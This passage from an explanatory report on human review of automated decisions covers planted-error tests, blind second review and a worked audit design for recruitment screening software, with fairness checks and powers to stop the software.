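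The other 15 errors are among the 800 cases that nobody reads. The AI was confident when it made them, and their number could grow without changing the reviewers' workload. The organisation therefore also needs to check a random sample of the 800.

The Swedish mammography trial provides the best support for dividing work in a similar way, but its program sorted women by their risk of cancer rather than by its own uncertainty, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore doesn't justify leaving 800 cases unread.

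### Planted errors and second readers

Planted cases measure how vigilant reviewers are. The organisation inserts cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI recommendation, then removes them before they can affect anyone. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Airport security staff take similar tests, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

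The mammogram experiment used the same technique in a laboratory. In a workplace, planted cases make errors more common, and staff who know about them may check more carefully. If so, the test improves review but overstates how many errors reviewers would catch without it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases that look artificial.

Blind second review avoids artificial cases. Another person checks a random sample of decisions without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Comparing the two reviewers gives an estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 AI errors in the sample and the second finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first reviewer has caught 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If that rate holds generally, the first reviewer's 30 errors are 75% of the total, so there are

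30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors.

Together, the reviewers found 36 errors, which leaves about four undetected. This estimate assumes the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle ones, the true number of undetected errors is higher. Ordinary double reading of mammograms is a precedent for using a second reviewer, although it covers every case rather than a sample.

### Time and freedom to disagree

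A smaller caseload gives reviewers time to look at the evidence. The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time and fair working conditions. By analogy, evidence that patent examiners search less when short of time also supports smaller caseloads. However, more time is expensive and does little for reviewers who, like the Dutch officials, lack the information they need.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without damaging their careers. An employer can ask for the same written reasons whether a reviewer accepts or rejects the AI's answer, so that agreeing isn't easier. It can also ban targets for the override rate and let staff report pressure from managers confidentially, as pilots can report safety problems. The Polish job centres show why reviewers need such protections, but not that any particular one works. The protections could also shelter reviewers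 with poor judgement, like the weaker bail judges, so an employer still has to check whether overrides are right.

### A design for 1,000 applications

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for customer service jobs. As in the earlier recruitment example, software transcribes each applicant's recorded answers and produces a score. It puts 250 people forward and proposes to reject 750. A careful review takes six minutes, and the company has budgeted 40 hours, enough for 400 reviews:

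| What recruiters review | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the software puts forward | 250 | Choose whom to interview |
| Random sample of proposed rejections | 100 | Estimate how many good applicants the software misses |
| Fictional applications with planted errors | 10 | Measure recruiters' vigilance |
| Second, blind review of a random sample | 40 | Measure how far recruiters agree |

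The company mixes the first three kinds in random order and hides the scores. Recruiters judge each application against written criteria, record their answer, then see the score and may change their mind. The audit counts their first answer, which the score can't have influenced. A planted error might be a strong recording with a garbled transcript and a low score. Ten such cases are too few to judge an individual recruiter, so the company combines the results of several hiring rounds. No rejections go out until the audit is complete.

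The company also compares groups of applicants, using information that recruiters don't see. It samples 50 rejections from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Put forward by the software | 150 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Proposed rejections | 450 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants in the sample of 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated suitable applicants among all rejections | 18 | 48 |

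The software puts forward the same share of each group, so its impact ratio, the measure New York City requires, is a perfect 1. Yet it seems to reject suitable applicants from Group B four times as often. Across both groups, it would reject about 66 suitable people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 100. Chance could just about produce the gap between the groups in samples this small, so the company should investigate before drawing conclusions. It should also compare how often recruiters change their first answer for each group, in case they trust low scores more readily for one group.

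For every applicant, the company logs the software version, the transcript and its quality, the score, and whether anybody opened the application. If a recruiter reviewed the application, the company also logs the recruiter's first and final answers and the reasons for them. It later adds the job performance of the people it hires, and records this as missing, not as failure, for everyone else. If most of the eight suitable applicants from Group B had garbled transcripts, the company can use the log to find everyone with a poor transcript, whichever group they belong to, and have recruiters listen to the recordings.

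The company decides in advance to stop using the scores if more than 5% of the applicants proposed for rejection appear suitable. Here the estimate is 8.8%, which is above the limit. The hiring manager can stop the software for this vacancy, and the technician can stop it for all vacancies, without asking anyone. Censinet recommends a similar power for hospitals. It advises restarting a model only after staff have fixed the cause, run the model without using its output, and obtained the clinical owner's approval. In the company, a compliance officer would approve the restart.

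Gaube and colleagues use "handover" to mean people taking over from a failing system. Here, handover means reviewing the other 650 proposed rejections, which takes another 65 hours. If the company has not set aside money for this, the manager is allowed to stop the software but cannot do so in practice.

Even if the software passes the audit, those 650 rejections would probably count as solely automated decisions under British and EU data protection law, so the company has to tell the applicants that the decisions were automated and offer a human review to anyone who asks.

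The parts of this design have different kinds of support:

| Part of the design | Basis | Source of support |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the score at first | Trials, with mixed results | Experiments on cognitive forcing |
| Sampling rejections | Analogy | DWP's checks on low-risk requests |
| Comparing errors between groups | Analogy | DWP's fairness assessment |
| Planted applications | Analogy | Airport security, laboratory experiments |
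| Second blind review | Analogy | Double reading of mammograms |
| Logging every application | Analogy | Hospital pilots of MedLog |
| Six-minute reviews and the 5% limit | Judgement | None specific to recruitment |
| Power to stop the software | Judgement | Inquiries into failures |

A company with many vacancies could test some of these choices itself. It could randomly assign half of its recruiters to see the score from the start, give both groups the same planted errors, and compare how many each group catches. It could test four-minute and eight-minute reviews in the same way.
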